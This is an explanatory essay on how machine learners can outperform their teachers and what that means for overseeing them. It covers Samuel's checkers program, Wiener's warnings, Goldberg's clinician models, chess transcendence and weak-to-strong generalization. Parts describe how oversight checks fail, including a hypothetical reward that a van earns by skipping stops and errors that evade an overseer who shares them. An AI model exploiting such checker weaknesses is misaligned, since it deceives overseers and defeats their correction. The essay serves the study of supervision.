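# When learners outperform their teachers, and what that means for supervising them

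## What does it mean for a learner to outperform its teacher?

In machine learning, engineers build a system by adjusting it on examples or on scored attempts, instead of writing out every step it should take. The system being trained is the learner. The teacher is whoever or whatever supplies the examples or scores, usually people but sometimes a program or another trained system. A learner outperforms its teacher when it does the task better than the teacher can.

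The overseer is the person or group who decides whether the learner's outputs are good enough to accept. Often the overseer is also the teacher, or has about the same skill. Supervision then becomes difficult once the learner is better than the overseer, who has to judge work they could not have produced.

### One task and four kinds of teaching

For example, a learner might have to choose the order of stops for a delivery van that leaves its depot each morning, visits twenty addresses and comes back. A shorter drive means a better order. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so nobody can try them all.

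A teacher can contribute to this in several ways. A demonstrator, such as an experienced driver, can plan routes for the learner to copy. A labeler, perhaps a dispatcher, can supply the answer the learner should give to a set question, such as which stop should follow the bakery. A judge can compare two of the learner's routes and pick the better one. A programmer can write the rules or the test, which here is a few lines of code that add up the distances. These roles require very different abilities. The demonstrator must be able to plan a route, but the judge only has to tell a better route from a worse one, and the programmer may have no driving experience.

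In imitation learning, engineers train the system to produce what its teachers would have produced. The learner uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute a probability for each address that might come next, given the map, the van's position and the stops already made. For each of many thousands of decisions that drivers really made, the engineers alter these numbers slightly to raise the probability that the learner gives to the driver's choice. Training therefore lowers the average of −log p(a | s), where s is the situation, a is the driver's choice and p is the learner's probability for that choice. The average reaches its minimum when the learner's probabilities match the drivers' own frequencies. If seven drivers in ten visit the bakery before the school and three in ten do the reverse, the ideal imitator gives 0.7 to the first order and 0.3 to the second. The formula doesn't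 include distance, so if going to the bakery first is a detour, the learner learns to take it too.

The argument that a learner cannot outperform its teacher assumes that learning means copying a single teacher's performance. A perfect copy would then be exactly as good as the original, and a flawed copy would most likely be worse. But most learners have many teachers, whose mistakes differ. Some also learn from feedback, such as a judge's verdict or a distance counter, which gives them no performance to copy.

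Reinforcement learning uses a score, the reward, in place of the example. The learner produces, say, eight routes for the same morning, and a program measures each one. Training then makes the choices in the shorter routes more likely and those in the longer routes less likely, and the learner produces eight more. Training raises the expected reward, which is the average score over all the routes the learner might produce, weighted by how likely it is to produce each one. No driver's skill limits how good the routes can get. Progress depends on whether the learner ever produces a better route than before, and on whether the score measures the right thing.

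Many tasks have no score that a program can compute. People can judge the attempts instead, but they are slow, so engineers often collect a limited number of human judgments and use them to train a reward model, a function that scores outputs in place of the human judge. When people judge which of two outputs is better, the method is called preference learning.

### Better by what measure, and better than whom?

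A claim that a learner has outperformed its teacher requires a measure of success that does not depend on the teacher. If the dispatcher's own routes serve as the answer key, a learner that finds a shorter route is marked wrong, and the best it can do is match the dispatcher exactly. The learner has to be judged against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or true score, whether or not anyone involved knows it. For the van, the ground truth is the distance on the road. For a legal opinion or a plan for a company, it is much harder to say what the ground truth would be, and harder still to obtain it.

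The claim also has to specify what the learner is compared with. The invented figures below give the kilometres that three drivers and a learner would need on three mornings.

| | Morning 1 | Morning 2 | Morning 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 40 | 52 | 49 | 47 |
| Driver B | 52 | 41 | 51 | 48 |
| Driver C | 49 | 47 | 42 | 46 |
| Shortest of the three | 40 | 41 | 42 | 41 |
| Learner | 44 | 43 | 45 | 44 |

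The learner beats the average driver (47) and the best driver (46). It does not beat the three drivers together, because every morning one of them had a shorter route than the learner's. The drivers might not reach 41 as a group, though, since somebody would have to pick the right route each morning, and a group that defers to its senior member may not manage that.

### Turing, Samuel and Wiener

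These questions are nearly as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. Turing expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment. A teacher who cannot see inside the pupil may still be the better player, but has to judge the pupil by what it does.

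Nine years later, Arthur Samuel (1959) reported a working case in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, assumed that the opponent would choose the replies that were worst for the program, and scored the position at the end of each line of play. The score was a weighted sum of sixteen board features, plus a separate term for the advantage in pieces. Samuel listed 38 candidate features, but the program had to learn which of them mattered, how much, and whether each was good or bad.

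It did so largely by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. AlphaZero later used this method to reach superhuman strength in chess and Go. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game. If looking ahead showed that the position a move later was better than the earlier score had implied, Alpha raised the weights of the features that had counted in favor of the earlier position, and if it was worse, Alpha lowered them. The other copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed throughout the game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. When Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero so that it would not stay stuck.

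Samuel wrote in the abstract that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the author of its program, within 8 or 10 hours of machine time. However, the body of the paper reports no match between Samuel and the program. Midway through a first series of 28 training games, some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel also compared the program with checkers masters, using their published games. For each game, Samuel counted the legal moves that the program rated below the master's moves (L) and those it rated above them (H), and computed (L − H)/(L + H). The result is 1 when the program always ranks the master's move first. This measures agreement, so a program stronger than the masters would have scored lower for preferring better moves than theirs.

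The program's win over Samuel, its author, was a real result, but he was one amateur, and stronger players could still beat it. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which draws on a 1997 book by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, recounts that the program won a much publicised game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the nation's foremost players. Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut title, and he lost after a plain blunder. In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won once and drew the rest. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. A year later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that it still could not outplay masters.

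It is also less paradoxical than it sounds, because Samuel's own skill at the board never entered the training and so didn't limit the program. He gave it the rules, the list of features and the knowledge that having more pieces is good, but deliberately left out standard openings and other human playing knowledge.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw something more troubling in the checkers programs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that they could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and had thereby escaped his "completely effective control". His argument rests more on the speed of machines than on their intelligence. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and people's criticism may therefore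 come too late to matter. An off switch is of little use to an operator who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, unless it malfunctions, puts out only what someone put into it. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment written after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified".

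Samuel and Wiener were to some extent arguing about different things. Samuel was right that the machine's goal comes from its programmer. In his checkers program, the experimenter fixes the sign of the piece-advantage term, and with the sign reversed the program gets better and better at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. It would learn the same game if the programmer reversed the sign by mistake. Samuel's point also doesn't answer Wiener's claim, the one that matters for an overseer, that the person who set the goal may be unable to follow the play well enough to notice trouble in time.

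### Ways of checking, and four questions

One way for an overseer to check a learner's output is to redo the task and compare answers. This works well while the overseer is better at the task than the learner, but once the learner is better, a disagreement may only mean that the overseer made a mistake.

Inspecting the work can reach further. On a flat map with straight roads, a round trip that crosses its own path is never the shortest, because reversing the stretch between the two crossing legs removes the crossing and saves distance. Someone who could never find the best route can therefore still reject many bad ones. (A route without crossings may still be a poor one.)

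The overseer can also test the output by its result, which for the van means driving the route and reading the odometer. This requires no planning skill, but the overseer gets the answer only after the fuel has been used, as the owner of the bottle factory did. Finally, the overseer can compare two outputs. This is often easier than scoring either one, but the better of two routes may still be bad.

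Which of these checks still work depends on how the learner came to outperform its teacher. Asking the same four questions about each mechanism helps to sort the cases.

1. Can a person recognise a good output on seeing it? Most people can see that a van is doubling back. Far fewer could tell the shortest route from one that is two per cent longer. The distance between producing an answer and recognising a correct one, the generation–verification gap, differs from task to task.

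2. Is there an outside test? An odometer gives the same reading whoever planned the route. It does not register that the pharmacy needed its parcel by nine. Wiener raised the same worry about a machine trained on war games: if the rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

3. Does training act on the checker's weaknesses? A check applied once, after training, meets whatever errors happen to be there. When the check supplies the reward, training favours any error that gets past it. Suppose the distance program fails to confirm that the van visited every address. The best possible score then goes to a van that never leaves the depot, and each attempt that skips a stop and scores well moves the learner in that direction. Samuel noticed a danger of this sort in the checkers program. Alpha adjusted its scoring to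 agree with its own later scoring, and it could have reached perfect agreement by relying on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented this by forcing the piece advantage to stay in the calculation.

4. Are the remaining errors ones the checker shares? Say that one route in ten is bad, and that the overseer's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts as right, is 20 per cent. Then two routes in a hundred are bad and get through. That figure holds only if the overseer is as likely to catch these errors as any others. If the drivers who trained the learner all believed that a certain bridge was closed to vans, and the overseer believes it too, every needless detour around the bridge will pass inspection, and the number of bad routes accepted can climb from two in a hundred towards ten.

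## How can imitation beat every person imitated?

A learner that only copies people can still outperform them if it leaves out some of their mistakes. Psychologists measured this effect decades before language models existed, using linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each piece of information by a weight and adding the results.

### Formulas that beat the clinicians they copied

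In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed judgments by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per patient, and rated the patients from least to most psychotic, with neurosis as the alternative diagnosis. Goldberg fitted a separate formula with 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then calculated how well the ratings and the formulas' predictions correlated with those diagnoses. A correlation of 1 means that predictions track the diagnoses perfectly, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

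The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The difference is small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas still did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation is that people apply their own policy unevenly. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, and this variation can only lower accuracy. A formula gives the same profile the same rating every time. On the other hand, a clinician may notice combinations of scores that a weighted sum cannot express, and the formula loses that insight. An equation from earlier research on judgment puts the gain and the loss side by side:

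judge's accuracy = G·E·S + C·√(1 − E²)·√(1 − S²)

Here E is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, S is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the psychologist's own formula, and G is the correlation between the predictions of that weighted sum and that formula. C measures valid insight that the psychologist's formula misses. The formula alone scores G·E, which for the typical psychologist was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency (S = 0.77) reduced the psychologist's score to 0.24, and the extra insight added a little under 0.05, leaving it slightly below the formula's.

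Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula, while a formula fitted to the average scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more and could lose some of the psychologists' insight. But the average did not beat every psychologist, since the most accurate one scored 0.39.

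Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared these formulas with ones that he and a colleague had built using random weights. They fixed only the direction in which each variable counted, so that good test scores always helped an applicant. In one task, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades. The average judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for the formulas copied from the judges, 0.51 for the random formulas, and 0.60 for a formula with equal weights. Across the five tasks that Dawes tabulated, formulas copied from judges did about as well as random ones. The people had contributed by knowing which variables mattered and in which direction, much as Samuel supplied the board features for the checkers program, and most of the remaining accuracy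 came from adding up the variables consistently.

Later reviews confirm the effect but find it modest. Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. The formula beat the judge in 42 of them, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts includes zero. A study of four weather-forecasting tasks found no gain. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), an earlier review of 259 task settings, found that formulas have a larger advantage when the outcome is predictable and the judges are inconsistent or inexperienced.

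No such formula can remove an error that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges all misunderstand what a piece of information is worth, a formula fitted to their judgments will contain the same mistake.

### Why an exact copy is only average

Today's imitation learners are vastly larger than Goldberg's formulas, but expectations for them are usually still modest. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the aim as generally to replicate an expert's behaviour, not to surpass it.

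Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the question into a definition. They call the teachers experts. Expert i gives output y to input x with probability f_i(y | x), a reward r(x, y) measures how good that output is, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test inputs. A learner f̂ transcends its k experts when

R(f̂) > max(R(f_1), …, R(f_k)).

The learner has to beat the best single expert over the whole test, but not the experts as a group, so the learner in the delivery example would pass.

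Under simple assumptions, an exact imitator can never outperform the best expert it imitates. Suppose every expert is equally likely to have answered each training input, and the learner has unlimited data. Training then brings the learner's output probabilities to the average of the experts' probabilities, (f_1 + … + f_k)/k. Each output adds to the expected reward in proportion to its probability, so the learner's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, (R(f_1) + … + R(f_k))/k. If three experts score 60, 70 and 80, their exact imitator scores 70.

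A learner can outperform every expert it imitates through the way it turns its probabilities into an answer. Temperature controls how far a model favours its most probable output. To sample at temperature τ, a language model usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 raises the most probable answer to about 0.66, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it above 0.99. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, which has the same effect near zero.) At very low temperatures, the learner almost always gives the answer that the experts, taken together, favour most, as if they had voted on every question.

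Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner outperforms the best expert at a low enough temperature exactly when its most probable answers score better than that expert does. They give two cases in which this happens. One is an idealised version of Goldberg's inconsistent clinician, in which a single expert knows the best answer but chooses at random a fixed share of the time. An exact copy of this expert makes mistakes just as often, but its most probable answer is always right because the mistakes are spread over all the possible outputs.

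In the other case, the experts know different things. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and one of three experts knows the right one while the other two guess at random. The right answer then has an average probability of (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, and each wrong answer has about 0.17. If each expert knows the answer to a different third of the questions, all three score 50 per cent, and so does a learner that reproduces their answers in the same proportions. But a learner that always gives the most probable answer scores 100 per cent.

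The advantage of imitating many experts depends on their making different mistakes. If experts are each right 70 per cent of the time on a question with two answers, and err independently, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 about 98 per cent. If they all make the same mistakes, adding more experts changes nothing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, similarly says that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can improve a pooled forecast more than a stronger one who repeats what the others already say.

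### Learning chess from weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess. They trained three separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, taken from a public archive of about a billion games played on the website Lichess. On rating scales like this one, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about three quarters of the points. Each model had 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned to predict the next character in text that contained only moves and results, with no board, rules or ratings. The team then played each model against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, with 100 games per level. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

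At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers at any temperature. In a match reported in *CHSM8* (2026), a newer chess model rated 1837 beat that model in 163 of 200 games and lost 7. This puts the older model 363 points lower, at roughly 1470, which is consistent with its failure to pass 1500, though the two rating scales may not match exactly.

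Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the version trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. This fits the familiar view that club players make reasonable moves until somebody blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, the most popular move is usually not a blunder, but a model sampling at temperature 1 will sometimes reproduce a player's blunder.

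After about move 15, nearly every position in a chess game is new, so no group of players has literally voted on it. The model has to treat the position as similar to others that players have faced, and the proofs do not cover that step.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. If so, players rated 1500 largely share their remaining weaknesses, and voting cannot remove them. To test this, the team measured how widely players spread their choices over the legal moves in positions that had come up more than 100 times. The spread was greatest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and smallest in the games of players rated up to 1500.

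That is the order the explanation requires, but there are only three data points, and they leave out most of the middle of the game. Stronger players would also agree more often simply because more of them find the best move, and the measure does not distinguish that agreement from a shared mistake. A simulation gives the explanation some support. Five artificial experts sorted data with noisy versions of the correct rule, and the learner beat the best of them when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading test, although that experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

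### Three ways to combine what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a learner can outperform its teachers. In skill denoising, the learner removes their scattered mistakes. In skill selection, it draws on whichever teacher knows the subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts that no single teacher had together.

They studied all three in an artificial world, a network of facts about people, countries and occupations with invented names, so that a language model could not already have learned them. Each simulated expert held some true and some false beliefs, and "wrote" paragraphs about those beliefs. The team trained a language model on these paragraphs, then asked it to complete the true facts.

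In the denoising experiment, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent at temperature 1. The model could beat the experts at temperature zero because the correct answer was usually the most common one, even without a majority. About 20 experts in 100 gave the correct answer, while the other 80 were spread over many false ones.

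Denoising fails when people share misconceptions, as they often do about subjects they do not know well. Selection can still work if the people who know a subject also write more about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, so that each scores 60 per cent on an even mix. If the person who knows each field writes nine tenths of the text on it, an exact imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84 per cent, without lowering the temperature. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof does not apply here, because it assumed that every expert is equally likely to have written about any question.

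Abreu and colleagues show that an exact imitator can beat both of two experts, a and b, only if the one who knows more about a question tends to write more about it. Formally, the average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) over the test questions must be greater than zero, where r is an expert's expected reward on a question and g is that expert's share of the training text on it. In their experiments, a model trained on experts who each knew only 10 per cent of the facts, or even 1 per cent, could reach near-perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept largely to their own subjects. On a topic where confident amateurs write more than specialists do, imitation would favour the amateurs' answers.

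Some newer methods estimate each teacher's reliability instead of relying on how much each one writes. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of the learner's own prediction and a random guess. With K possible labels, labeler i gives label y with probability β_i·p(y) + (1 − β_i)/K, where p is the learner's prediction and β_i is the labeler's reliability. Training adjusts the reliabilities together with the model and needs no correct labels, only a record of who gave which label. On three collections of real crowd labels, with labelers chosen for their very uneven quality, the method came first in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative (sometimes majority voting) by an average of 2.9 percentage points. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) applies a related idea to demonstrators, alternating between scoring the demonstrated actions and re-estimating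 each demonstrator's skill as the share of that person's actions that score well.

These methods can reduce the influence of careless teachers, but they have no independent source of truth. They rate a labeler as reliable when the labels fit a pattern the learner can learn. A widespread misconception is also a pattern, so the people who hold it would look reliable. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated labelers with systematic errors, but gave each labeler a different error.

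Generalization requires more than choosing the right expert. Suppose that one expert knows in which country a novelist was born, and another knows the capital of that country. Neither can name the capital of the novelist's native country, but a learner trained on both might. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a language model of one billion parameters, which learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also gave it 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, to show what such questions look like. On two-step questions that no expert could answer, the model was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that relied on statistical shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Phrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent, and having the model write out the intermediate step raised it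 to over 60 per cent. Writing out the step turns the problem into one of choosing the right expert, because each half of the question is then a fact that some expert knew.

Two of the simulated experts could have answered these questions by talking to each other, so the model outperformed every individual expert without going beyond what the group knew. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover "skill discovery".

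### The errors that remain

Zhang and colleagues caution that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised. They also did not show that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. The learner in their theory only picks out an answer that the experts already give.

This is partly good news for an overseer, because the answers stay familiar and a person with ordinary knowledge of the subject can follow them. But voting also changes which errors remain for the overseer to find, as a hypothetical example shows.

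Suppose a large group of experts independently answer 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On 90 of the questions, every expert has a 0.7 chance of being right. The other 10 are misleading, and every expert has a 0.3 chance. The group is so large that the majority answer is always the one each expert is more likely to give. One learner reproduces the experts' answer frequencies exactly, and another always gives the majority answer. The overseer is an expert picked at random, who answers each question without seeing the learner's answer and accepts the learner's answer if the two match.

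An average expert gets 90 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 66 questions right, and so does the exact imitator. The majority model gets all 90 ordinary questions right and all 10 misleading ones wrong. Of the exact imitator's 34 errors, 27 are on ordinary questions and 7 are on misleading ones. The overseer makes the same error 30 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 70 per cent of the time on misleading ones, so it accepts 27 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.7 = 13 of the imitator's errors. It accepts 10 × 0.7 = 7 of the majority model's errors.

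| Per 100 questions | Exact imitator | Majority model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66 | 90 |
| Right answers that the overseer rejects | 21 | 27 |
| Wrong answers | 34 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that the overseer accepts | 13 | 7 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 38% | 70% |

The majority model is better to use, since fewer errors get through in total. But the overseer catches a much smaller share of the errors it does make, and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers the overseer accepts) rises from 38 to 70 per cent. The overseer's rejections are also less reliable. Half of the 42 rejections are correct with the exact imitator, but only 3 of 30 are with the majority model. If the overseer replaced every rejected answer from the majority model with their own, the score would fall from 90 back to 66.

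A larger panel does not help if it comes from the same population, because many such experts, deciding by majority, would agree with the majority model on every question and accept all 10 errors. The learner's probabilities don't reveal the errors either, since it assigns 0.7 to the right answer on an ordinary question and 0.7 to the wrong answer on a misleading one.

The figures depend on the assumptions. If there were no misleading questions, the majority model would make no errors. If an overseer could study the learner's reasons before deciding, they might catch some of the 7 accepted errors, or a persuasive explanation might lead them to accept more. With more than two possible answers, an overseer who is also wrong may choose a different wrong answer and so still notice a disagreement. Whatever the exact numbers, voting removes the errors on which experts differ and keeps those that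 most of them share.

A similar trade-off appears when language models estimate how a particular group would label something. One person's label is a noisy guide to the group's average, because people within the group differ. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a single model estimate was about as accurate as the pooled labels of three to five people from the group. The model is more accurate than a single person when the square of its bias plus its variance is smaller than the variance among the people. Averaging repeated answers from the model helps little, because its answers hardly vary and averaging doesn't remove the bias.

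Finding errors that a crowd shares requires a check from outside the crowd. Goldberg had the patients' diagnoses, and Zhang and colleagues had games against Stockfish. Where no such test exists, an overseer with a different background may be more useful than a more skilled one with the same training. An AI judge doesn't necessarily have a different background, since it may have learned from much the same text. Training on a weaker model's labels can make this problem worse, because there may be no other teachers to outvote that model's systematic mistakes.

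When the learner has selected or combined knowledge, its answers have to go to overseers who know the relevant fields. A lawyer, for example, is a poor judge of an answer about cryptography. No one person knew enough to check the answers to the two-step questions, but if the model writes down the country as well as the capital, one expert can check the novelist's birthplace and another can check the capital.

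## Can a strong model learn the right answers from a weaker teacher?

A learner trained on one weak teacher's labels can be more accurate than that teacher, even with no other teachers to outvote its mistakes, provided the learner fails to copy some of them.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this effect to study a problem they expected to face later, when people would have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they put a small language model in place of the human teacher and a large one in place of the superhuman learner. Researchers now call the effect weak-to-strong generalization and the large model the student.

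### The 2023 experiment

Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had already gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The team first trained the small model, the teacher, on true labels for a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained the large model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the large model on true labels. That copy's score serves as a ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could have done.

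The main measure is the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the student 75 and a ceiling model trained on the true labels 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, for a score of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1.

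The results varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, which the team turned into questions with two possible answers, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of the 2019 model GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. In chess puzzles, which asked for the best move in a position, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but more than 40 per cent when the teacher was only a little weaker. For a given teacher, a larger student recovered less.

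In the third task, reward modelling, students predicted which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer. They usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. This result is discouraging for supervision because a reward model replaces the human judge. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

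The most successful of the several methods tried adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when it contradicts the teacher's label. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher's label is "no". Ordinary training pushes the student towards "no", and the extra term pushes it back towards "yes", so the student can keep a confident answer despite a wrong label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It slightly worsened smaller students' results and did not help on some tasks. The term rewards confidence, justified or not, so it can only work when the student's confident answers are mostly right.

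Closing nearly 80 per cent of the gap still leaves a large difference in practice. According to OpenAI's research summary, *weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 trained in this way by a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between its predecessors GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Training in smaller steps helped in chess. The teacher trained a slightly larger model, which labelled examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest student. This made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling. But recovery in reward modelling rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any judgments of which reply was better.

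### Why the student does not copy every mistake

Students copied many of their teachers' errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which would be impossible if they had agreed only on correct answers. In the example with scores of 60 and 75, the student might give the teacher's answer on 55 of the 60 questions the teacher got right and 20 of the 40 it got wrong. If each question has two possible answers, the student corrects the other 20 errors and makes 5 new ones, so it scores 55 + 20 = 75.

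Burns and colleagues' main explanation for the corrected errors is that the student already has better features than the teacher. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that tracks something about the input, such as whether a film review is favourable. If the student gained such a feature in pretraining, it doesn't need the teacher's labels to learn what a favourable review is. The labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction wanted, and even labels with many mistakes can do that.

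One of their experiments supports this account. The team froze the student's internal numbers, fitted a simple weighted sum of them to the true labels, and got an average accuracy of 72 per cent. When they first trained the student on the weak labels and then fitted the weighted sum to the true labels, accuracy rose to 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a student trained entirely on true labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the student's internal numbers. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. In their model, pretraining narrows the search to a small family of possible features, and training on the weak labels then identifies the right one. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that family, not on the much larger number of inputs.

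The performance gap recovered can make a teacher look more useful than it was if the student already knew most of the answers. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small teacher scored 43.1 per cent on a set of general-knowledge tests, and a student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8 before any teaching. Training on the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 74.7, and training on true labels raised it to 81.2. The performance gap recovered is (74.7 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1), or 0.83, but the untaught student would already have scored 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untaught student's score, and the teacher's labels recovered only 12 per cent of the gap between that score and the score from training on true labels.

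Students also avoid copying some of their teacher's mistakes because those mistakes follow no pattern. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a critical essay on the method, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who knows the language can't predict where the next typo will fall, so they learn much as they would from a mostly corrected edition.

Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, explain how a strong model can learn the right answers from a weaker teacher, using an artificial task modelled on images. For example, a teacher might recognise dogs only by their faces. When a photo shows just a tail, the teacher guesses and is wrong half the time. But many photos show both a face and a tail, and the teacher labels those correctly. The student can learn from them that tails also indicate dogs, and so recognise dogs in the photos where the teacher guessed.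 The student would have to memorise the teacher's wrong guesses one by one to reproduce them.

A strong student will learn its weaker teacher's mistakes if training goes on for long enough. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with plenty of data, the student's error fell almost to zero while it still disagreed with some of the teacher's labels, then rose to about the teacher's level when training continued until it matched them all. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in reward modelling, where accuracy often peaked and began to fall during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have improved recovery by about 5 percentage points there and 15 on language tasks, but they could find the peak only by checking the true labels.

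A student may also be regularised differently from its teacher, meaning its training penalises complicated solutions more or less heavily. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits the random noise in its training data. A student with a suitable penalty smooths out some of that noise, much as Goldberg's formulas smoothed out the clinicians' inconsistency.

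### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Several theorists have tied the student's gain to its misfit, which is how far its answers remain from the teacher's labels after training. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the general form:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + slack

If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.08 and the slack 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.13.

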